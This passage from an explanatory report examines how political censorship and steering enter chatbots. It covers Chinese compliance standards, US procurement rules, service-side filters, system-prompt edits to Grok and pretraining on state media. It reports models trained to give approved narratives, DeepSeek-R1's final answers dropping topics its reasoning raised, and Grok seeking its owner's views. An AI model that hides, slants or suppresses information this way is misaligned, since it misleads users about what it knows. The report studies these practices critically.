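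The 2025 standard also describes how a company can get a model to pass the test. The company can collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model and test it again. It can also have staff write or label examples that cover the listed risks, have a reviewer approve each one, and fine-tune the model on them. These steps turn the regulation's phrase "harming the national image" into a set of questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and training moves the model towards the acceptable ones.

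A filter alone may not be enough to pass. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and the 90% mark applies to that content. If assessors follow this definition, software that deletes bad answers afterwards would not raise the score, and a company would have to change the model itself.

### Which behaviour passes

Suppose a company asks its model all 500 questions in each refusal bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 475 of the forbidden questions and at most 25 of the permitted ones. The four models below are invented.

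| Model's behaviour | Forbidden questions refused | Permitted questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Refuses only the most extreme requests | 430 | 5 | Fails |
| Refuses anything about Chinese politics | 500 | 180 | Fails |
| Refuses forbidden questions and answers nearly all others | 480 | 15 | Passes |

The permitted bank must include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses everything about the political system will probably fail. But it can't answer freely either, because the separate test of 1,000 risky questions penalises answers that harm the national image. An answer that follows the official account satisfies both tests. The thresholds therefore reward this kind of narrative steering on the permitted questions, while rewarding refusal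 on the other set of political questions.

This may help explain the shift from refusal to steering that Frank found in Qwen models. But the 5% cap on unnecessary refusals has been in place since February 2024, and DeepSeek's newest models still refuse often. One likely reason is that each company builds its own question banks. The standard sets the categories and the minimum number of questions, but not the questions themselves. One company may put a question about Tiananmen in the forbidden bank while another leaves it out and trains its model to give an approved answer, and both could pass.

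The legal force of these numbers is also uncertain. The 2025 version moved the refusal thresholds from the main text to an appendix of reference methods. The main text keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers, but for refusals it requires only that a model decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer the rest. The CSET translators write in their introduction to the Standardization Administration of China text that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

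### Enforcement since 2025

On 30 April 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began "Clear and Bright", a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) summarises what the regulator announced that June. Authorities had removed more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of illegal content and 3,700 accounts. The regulator also said that Alibaba's Tongyi platform had improved its data governance, the social network Xiaohongshu had fine-tuned its models to reduce risks, and MiniMax was adding labels to the metadata of generated files.

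Fine-tuning is the only item on that list that clearly changes how a model answers, and the regulator did not link it to politics. Most of the campaign concerned other abuses. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that officials in the city looked for apps that undress people in photographs and unauthorised copies of faces and voices, as well as unregistered AI services. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* adds that several platforms there had skipped the mandatory security assessment. The campaign is good evidence that the filing system has consequences, but it is weak evidence about political answers.

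The 2026 campaign came closer to the training process. On 30 April the regulator announced that it would spend four months examining, among other things, whether companies had registered their large models, how they reviewed safety and whether their training datasets were secure, according to the government website gov.cn. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) adds data poisoning, the planting of harmful text in training data, to the list of targets. By July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products and nine open-source datasets, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). Developers everywhere can train on a public dataset, so removing one can affect models whose makers the regulator never contacted. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation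 into AI application* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax, in connection with the July results.

China also added a rule in 2026 for services that imitate human companions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview for the law firm Han Kun, describes the country's system of AI regulation as broadly complete with this addition.

### The American neutrality order

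The United States has no comparable federal law on what chatbots may tell the public about politics. The government has used its purchasing power instead. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

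The word "intentionally" makes the source of a model's political behaviour relevant. If a model leans left because of the text it learned from, and nobody at the company wanted that, the developer has arguably not broken this part of the order. The requirement that the model be neutral has no such limit, so an agency could object to a lean that the developer neither intended nor knew about.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance contains no test questions or pass marks. Agencies must ask the seller for documents such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They may also ask for the results of bias tests,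 such as those using paired prompts on political topics, and about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A company selling a product built on a Chinese model might then have to disclose what Chinese law had required. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

Some critics call these rules too weak, and others call them too strict. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets sellers evaluate their own models and demands little scrutiny of existing contracts. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. It called the draft unworkable because language models give probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese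 summary of American press reports. The alliance asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

The industry got most of what it wanted. The final clause, effective 19 October 2026, requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The seller must also report within seven days any major change that makes the model more biased.

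The day after that clause took effect, the Pentagon told its purchasing offices that complying with the White House directives was mandatory, and gave them contract language they could adapt. So the neutrality principles still apply, but how strictly they bind a seller depends on which agency is buying. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

A government testing a chatbot could easily find political lean to object to. 商傳媒 reports a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only the right-leaning side. The American rules set no numerical limit on lean, so a seller can't know in advance whether such a result would lose it a contract.

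A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would apply to more than government purchases. In a draft statement of 1 July 2026, summarised by the law firm Merits & Tree, the commission argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it presents its AI as objective while suppressing or steering answers for undisclosed reasons. Under this theory, a company could avoid liability by disclosing its political aims, whereas the purchasing order discourages such aims even when they are disclosed.

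Few other democracies have tried to regulate chatbots' political opinions directly. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India's technology ministry advised platforms that their AI should not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to seek permission before releasing unreliable models, but withdrew that demand two weeks later. The European Union's AI Act classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but it does not require neutral answers.

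### What the American companies publish

Four large American developers have written rules for political answers, some in much more detail than others. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them to take an objective point of view by default and never to pursue an agenda of their own. On a contested question, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give more attention to those with good evidence. OpenAI also states that no topic is off limits in itself.

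Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on heated issues such as abortion. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some users dislike the answer. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to have it write one-sided arguments for debate practice.

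Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for several perspectives on a divisive subject unless the user asks for a particular one. xAI has published the instructions it gives Grok. The July 2025 version for Grok 4 allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a fixed format on a subjective political question and instead pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint." A researcher who forces Grok to answer yes or no may therefore be working against its instructions.

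These documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may not behave that way. OpenAI's stated goal of objectivity did not prevent the lean that the *Washington Post* found in GPT-5.5. But outsiders can check the model against the documents. Chinese companies do not publish their question banks, so their users can't tell whether a refusal follows the company's rules or is a mistake.

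### Where law and company policy differ

Any Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must comply with Article 4, whereas an American company can avoid the American order's requirements by not selling to the government, and can still keep all its other customers. China also prohibits certain content whether or not it is true, while the American order requires truthful answers and does not prescribe any account of history.

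This difference may be smaller than it looks. Training is expensive, so a developer will probably sell the government much the same model that it offers everyone else, and a condition in a federal contract can then also shape the answers the public gets. The terms are also vague. GSA can test a model for bias, ideological content and any other factors the government chooses, so a company that fears losing a large contract may avoid a subject altogether, much as a Chinese company does when it guesses what harms the national image.

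Early in 2026, the U.S. government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful purposes", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The dispute was over permitted uses, not political answers, but other suppliers could see that they might lose federal business if they disagreed with the government.

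The comparison with China is limited because American companies can contest the government's demands. Anthropic then sued the government, and Trump later said that he no longer considered the company a threat to national security. GSA softened its clause after companies objected in public. Chinese companies can also influence the rules, since they help draft the standards, but they have no similar way to contest the ban on criticism itself. Pressure in the United States could grow if agencies start to use their testing rights, but so far it is much weaker than in China, where compliance is a legal condition for operating.

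## Filters and instructions outside the model's training

A company can change what its chatbot tells people about politics without retraining the model. It can put a filter between the model and the user, or edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Users see only the final answer, so they can easily mistake a restriction added this way for something the model learned.

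On 21 October 2026, during the American election campaign, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, and told them to name one candidate. It used each company's API, the paid interface through which other software sends questions to a model. When the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. A tester would therefore have recorded the chatbots as neutral or partisan depending on whether they used the apps or the API.

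Even the API results depended on the settings. With web search on, GPT refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok refused 375 times. Convovo then turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Under these conditions, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so either could explain Grok's refusals.

### The steps of a filtered exchange

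*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in February 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on filters. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each of five Chinese services all 240 versions five times, with web search on and a new chat for every question. Their software typed into the websites as a user would and recorded the data passing between the browser and the company's server, so they could see text that the server had sent but the user never got to read.

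The service first runs the question through a filter. If the filter blocks it, the model never writes an answer. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the killings.

If the question passes, the service may search the web, and some services block at this stage too. Kimi did so 121 times after the search results arrived but before the answer began. The search results may also affect whether a service blocks the exchange. When they included Wikipedia, which China blocks, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 exchanges, while Qwen blocked 34 of 373.

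The model then writes its answer, and the server sends it in pieces while a filter checks the text. If the filter flags the text partway through, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen remove what the user has already seen and show an error message. When asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a DeepSeek answer listing Chinese Nobel laureates that disappeared entirely when it reached "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name.

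A block can also affect the rest of the conversation. After a block, Baidu's service and Doubao suggest changing the subject, and some of Baidu's blocks include a marker whose name suggests that the service should clear the chat history. China's Interim Measures also tell providers to warn, restrict or cut off people who use a service for illegal activity. Ablove and colleagues could not observe how often services take these steps against users who persist, because they opened a new chat for each question. Many Chinese services require a mainland phone number, which is tied to the owner's identity card, so a user who loses an account may find it hard to open another.

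| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | The answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 117 | The answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | The answer (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | The question (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | The question (89%) |

All five companies operate under the same rules, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance. A low number of blocked questions, like a low number of refusals, doesn't rule out steering.

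Filters on questions were much more consistent than filters on answers. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before answering, it did so in all five attempts. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but in only 29 of these did it do so every time. This is probably because the question stays the same, while the model writes a new answer on each attempt that may not contain the offending words. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five attempts in every language, presumably because almost any answer contains Xi's name, even one that criticises no one.

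A filter's behaviour can also depend on the language of the question. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory when they were in English, but usually answered them in full in Chinese. Models tend to be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, so a comparison of languages on Qwen's website would mix the filter's effect with the model's, and the two can work in opposite directions.

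### Telling a filter from a refusal

A question blocked by a filter can look exactly like a refusal by the model. DeepSeek gave no warning when its filter stopped a question, and Doubao's filter inserted an ordinary apology. A model's own refusal can just as easily be mistaken for a filter's. Noels and colleagues took a repeated stock sentence as a sign of a filter, but Ablove and colleagues found 57 refusals that the models had apparently written themselves, including 36 from DeepSeek's model in identical words.

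Repeating a question helps a little in identifying where a refusal comes from. A question that drew one of these refusals did so in about three of five attempts on average, whereas the question filters blocked a question every time it was asked. But answer filters are also inconsistent, so an occasional refusal could come from either the model or an answer filter.

Filters did far more of the visible blocking than the models did. The filters on Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone blocked 1,118 times, while the models of all five services refused 57 times. This comparison probably understates how restricted the models are, because a filter that stops a question hides what the model would have written. Some answers that were not blocked still showed steering. When asked five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen once called it a normal rotation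 of officials. The other four times, it acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an affair.

Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law, so companies also need filters. That was a reasonable reading of models from early 2025, but it may be less true now, because Frank recorded very high steering scores for later Qwen models. Ablove and colleagues also found similar blocking when testing from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but they did not test from mainland China, where the same companies might filter differently.

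### DeepSeek's API and 646 censored topics

An API usually adds fewer filters and instructions than an app, so it gives a closer view of the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and the API returns both, so the researchers could check whether the answer left out anything the reasoning had mentioned.

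Researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of censored Chinese material, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. Every topic was linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. For comparison, the researchers also asked it about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics, or 1.9%. In four cases the API sent the error message "Content Exists Risk", and in eight it sent a blank reply. The error messages clearly came from the service, because they arrived without any reasoning or answer. The blank replies probably did too, though a technical fault could also produce them.

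On another 72 topics, or 11.1%, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question but the final answer contained none. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics. It was most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and more common for specific events than for general themes. It did not occur for technology or the environment. According to Qiu and colleagues, most of these 72 topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

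However, the 11.1% is a poor estimate of how often R1 steers, because counting keywords is a crude test. An answer that discussed the topic in other words would count as an omission, and a plain refusal might too, since it need not repeat the keywords. An answer that named the topic and then gave the official account would not count as one.

To estimate what R1 would have written without suppression, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, and compared V3's answers with R1's. On 52 topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not R1's. On general themes, R1 more often used words such as "innovation", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of R1's answers with its reasoning, because V3 has restrictions of its own and received the reasoning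 as bare text to respond to. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "objective", "dimension" and "review", which V3 may have used because it was assessing that text.

The 72 omissions seem more likely to have come from the model than from a filter, because the filters that Ablove and colleagues observed stop or delete an answer but don't write a new one. But DeepSeek has not said whether any other step comes between the reasoning and the answer, so an outside intervention remains possible.

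The two studies, conducted at about the same time, suggest that blocking depends heavily on the interface. DeepSeek's website blocked 230 of 1,200 attempts, or 19%, while its API returned an error or a blank on 1.9% of topics. The studies used different questions and models, so the tenfold difference is only approximate. But an audit through the API would probably miss most of the blocking that ordinary users encounter. Qiu and colleagues also contrast their low figure with a much higher one for distilled versions of R1, whose restrictions can have a different origin.

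### System prompts and the changes to Grok

A system prompt can change the content of an answer, whereas a filter can only block it. The software places the prompt ahead of the user's message, and the model generates its answer from both. If the company edits the prompt, every new conversation starts with the new instructions.

The best-documented case is Grok, which answers users on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025 a change to Grok's system prompt briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI, Musk's AI company, blamed an employee. In May, an unauthorised change by someone at xAI caused Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company then promised to publish its system prompts, according to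 *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Outsiders could now match changes in Grok's answers to changes in its instructions.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI also told the model to give politically incorrect answers. The *New York Times* measured the effect of such edits by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API with system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one exchange, in which reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt.

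By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But they had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An expert told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. The *Times* result supports this but also suggests that a company can't reliably choose the direction of the change on every issue.

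xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, so anyone who simply compared the public chatbot in May and July would have confused a new model with new instructions. The reporters avoided this by applying the old prompts themselves, provided that they used one model throughout. They also tested a version sold to businesses without the public chatbot's instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant.

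Other software around a model can also have political effects. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The Decoder links this to the "politically incorrect" instruction. In a statement reposted in *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The company said this code was independent of the language model. xAI had an interest in clearing its model, but both explanations place the immediate cause outside the model.

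A prompt can also mask a tendency that the model already has. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. It also noted in the prompt that it was still working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

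Outsiders can rarely work out what a company changed if they don't have the old prompts and the old model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its early answers, while Grok 4.3 took a position on the first question with 34% of strongly liberal users. The data cannot show why, and nobody can check because Grok 3 is no longer available.

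*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to detect ideological steering from a chatbot's answers alone. The method appeared to work on Grok 4's real system prompt after a single, deliberate edit made it favour a conservative Christian worldview. Retraining could presumably shift the answers in the same way.

### Running the model without the service

Researchers can separate a model from its service most cleanly by downloading its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and running them on another computer. The download excludes the company's filters and search tool, and the researchers write the system prompt themselves or leave it out. Some downloaded models come with a default prompt, so researchers should check for one.

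Running a model's weights without the chat service removes the error messages and vanishing answers, but refusals and steering can remain. Casademunt and colleagues worked with the weights of Qwen3-32B, so no service filter could have caused the omissions and denials they recorded.

If a restriction persists when researchers run a model's weights with no filter and no system prompt, it must come from training, though this test cannot show whether the model learned it in pretraining or later. The test requires access to the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models. A Chinese company's app may also run a model that the public cannot download. For example, the Qwen website that Ablove and colleagues tested used Qwen2.5-Max, whose weights Alibaba did not release. Researchers who rent a downloadable model from a hosting company may also encounter that company's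 filters, which is why the Oversight Board switched them off.

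## What pretraining text contributes

A model could first learn to steer its answers during pretraining. If most documents in its corpus (the collection of text it trains on) continue the words "the central government has" with praise, a model that predicts praise will make fewer errors than one that predicts criticism. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the developer may have collected those documents only because they were free and plentiful.

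The simplest way for a corpus to shift a model's position is to contain more text supporting one side. When a government has hundreds of newspapers print the same article, a web archive ends up with many versions of one view, and models memorise repeated phrases more readily than rare ones. Deleting text can have the same effect without any propaganda. Suppose people write 600 posts about a protest that criticise the authorities and 400 that support them. If censors delete 550 of the critical posts, the supportive ones outnumber those that remain by eight to one.

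The language of the question also affects the answer, because a model draws more heavily on text in that language. Few people outside Turkmenistan write about its politics in Turkmen, so answers in Turkmen depend mostly on what people there can publish. When asked in English, the same model can draw on foreign reporting.

A government can influence a model through its pretraining text, even if it does not control the company that makes the model. Recent debate about political influence has mostly concerned who owns and trains a model, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*.

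### State-coordinated text in Chinese web data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of influence in six linked studies, five of them about China. They began with two collections of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

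The researchers compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

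Waight and colleagues found about 12 matching documents for every document containing passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which is a large share for text that one government wrote or approved. They also report a ratio of 41 to one, but it exaggerates the difference because it compares copied passages found anywhere on the web with pages from Chinese Wikipedia's site alone.

Most of this text had spread well beyond its original publishers. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company and a website for reading fiction. Most documents shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. The researchers think the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than direct copies of scripted news do.

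CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what text they train on. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether five GPT and Claude models had memorised phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, gave the models the first ten words of each, and compared the continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from other web pages.

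One memorised phrase combines three party slogans: "Xi Jinping Thought", the "four consciousnesses" and the "four confidences". The ordinary phrases include website disclaimers saying that a reposted article does not represent the site's own views. A model could have learned the slogans from any page that quotes them, even a critical one. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of them. This makes it likely that the training data included whole articles, but it doesn't show that the articles changed what the models say about China.

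### An experiment on Llama 2

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Training a large commercial model twice, with and without the state-coordinated text, would be the best test, but it would be far too expensive.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 2 on different texts. The first received scripted news, and the second received unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third received ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state-coordinated media. Each version trained on up to 64,000 documents and then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those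 of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. An unchanged model would score 50%. The measure counts even slight improvements in tone, so the result doesn't mean that 80% of the answers praised the government. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said that it was. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

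Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, though less so than scripted articles did. The scripted and unscripted articles both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so the difference between their effects is good evidence that the scripts themselves mattered. But because ordinary web pages also produced a slant, removing all recognisable state-coordinated text would not remove it. Censorship may have left those pages with little criticism, or their authors may have liked their government. The model trained on web pages also produced false claims that local elections in China were fair and that the country had a multi-party system, while the model trained on unscripted news produced an answer that included the need for government approval of candidates.

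Llama 2 was small for its time and already old when the paper came out. The researchers chose it partly because it fits on a single graphics processor but still writes coherent text. Its age was also an advantage, because a newer multilingual model might already have been trained on the text whose effect the researchers wanted to measure. Meta had used very little Chinese text to train Llama 2, so its training data probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated media.

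The same choice makes the result harder to apply to commercial models. A model trained on little Chinese text has few other documents in the language to offset a new batch, so 6,400 articles may change it much more than they would change GPT-4o. The articles also came last in pretraining, and models tend to retain late material better than early material. In a commercial corpus, similar articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. Finally, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than training the whole network.

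Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and reached the same conclusions. They also found that translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect, so even a few thousand examples unrelated to Chinese politics could partly offset what the model had learned from the news articles.

The scripted news also affected the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and weaker in English. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, so a model represents parts of the two languages with the same tokens, and training on one can change its answers in the other.

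### Chinese and English questions to commercial models

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text in this way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants fluent in Chinese could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about another country. The second figure is an average, and some questions about other countries drew clearly more favourable answers in Chinese while others drew clearly less favourable ones.

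The researchers extended the comparison to 828 questions about six countries, using a model as the judge. On questions about China, GPT-3.5 gave the more favourable answer in Chinese in 72.6% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 84.0%. Among Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. At least in these two families, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but their answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language.

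Researchers' questions may not resemble what people really ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 952 questions that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Most of the questions came from conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and the rest came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also read a sample of 98 shared conversations about Chinese politics. In nearly half of them, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so any slant could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

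A language gap has several possible causes besides scripted news. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for reasons of their own, and deleting criticism would produce a gap even if the state published nothing. If a company trains its model to give balanced answers mainly in English, its Chinese answers could also be less balanced. The warmth towards Russia and North Korea matches the line of Chinese state media, but it could equally reflect opinions many Chinese writers hold.

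A further comparison suggests that corpus effects of this kind are smaller than the differences between developers. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on the same questions in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, whether they were in Chinese or English. A slant shared by every model that trains on the Chinese web could not produce this difference, but post-training may not explain all of it, because DeepSeek may have used a different mix of pretraining text.

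### The 37-country audit

Waight and colleagues then ran a separate test of whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 other countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that text in the language comes mostly from one media system. Poland qualifies, but Egypt would not, because most Arabic speakers live elsewhere. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to two GPT and two Claude models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

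The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its own language. Where the press was freest, the more favourable answer came about equally often in either language, or slightly less often in the national one. The researchers suggest that competing newspapers have a reason to print bad news.

Waight and colleagues replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, in case the gap arose because English-language journalism is especially harsh about repressive governments. The pattern held with Spanish for all four models, and with Chinese for every model except Claude Sonnet. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the 37 languages and mostly found no link between the answers and press freedom, so the models were not just more positive in certain languages.

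Only six countries fall into the lowest category of press freedom: India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. They differ from Norway or Denmark in much more than press freedom, including how much text exists online in their languages. The measure is also imperfect, because some questions about leaders concerned opposition politicians, and praise for them is not praise for the government. On its own, this audit would be weak evidence that state control of the media causes the pattern.

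The models in these audits all date from 2024 or earlier. For the project's website, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country audit on models that were current when the paper came out. The newer models completed the phrases substantially more often than the older ones. *Memorization Evidence*, the website's page on this test, describes two changes to the method. The researchers now look for the missing words anywhere in the response, which can only raise the count, but they rescored the older models the same way. They also told only the new models to continue the text directly. Some of the increase may come from that instruction, and some from size, since larger models memorise more of everything. Ozerov's tests are clearer evidence that the language gap has persisted in models of late 2026.

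Together, the six studies are good evidence that state-coordinated text makes models more favourable to the governments behind it. The experiment on Llama 2 shows that this effect is possible, and the audits show the expected pattern in models that people use. Nobody has measured how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from this text, because nobody outside the companies can remove it and retrain the model. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this, and they believe that governments have so far had this influence without planning it, which is a separate problem from planting documents deliberately.

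The studies also measure only how favourable an answer is. They are evidence about narrative steering and stated positions, but not about refusals, which the researchers removed from several of the tests. Pan and Xu did compare refusals across languages, and found that missing Chinese text could explain only some of the refusals.

### Left and right in English corpora

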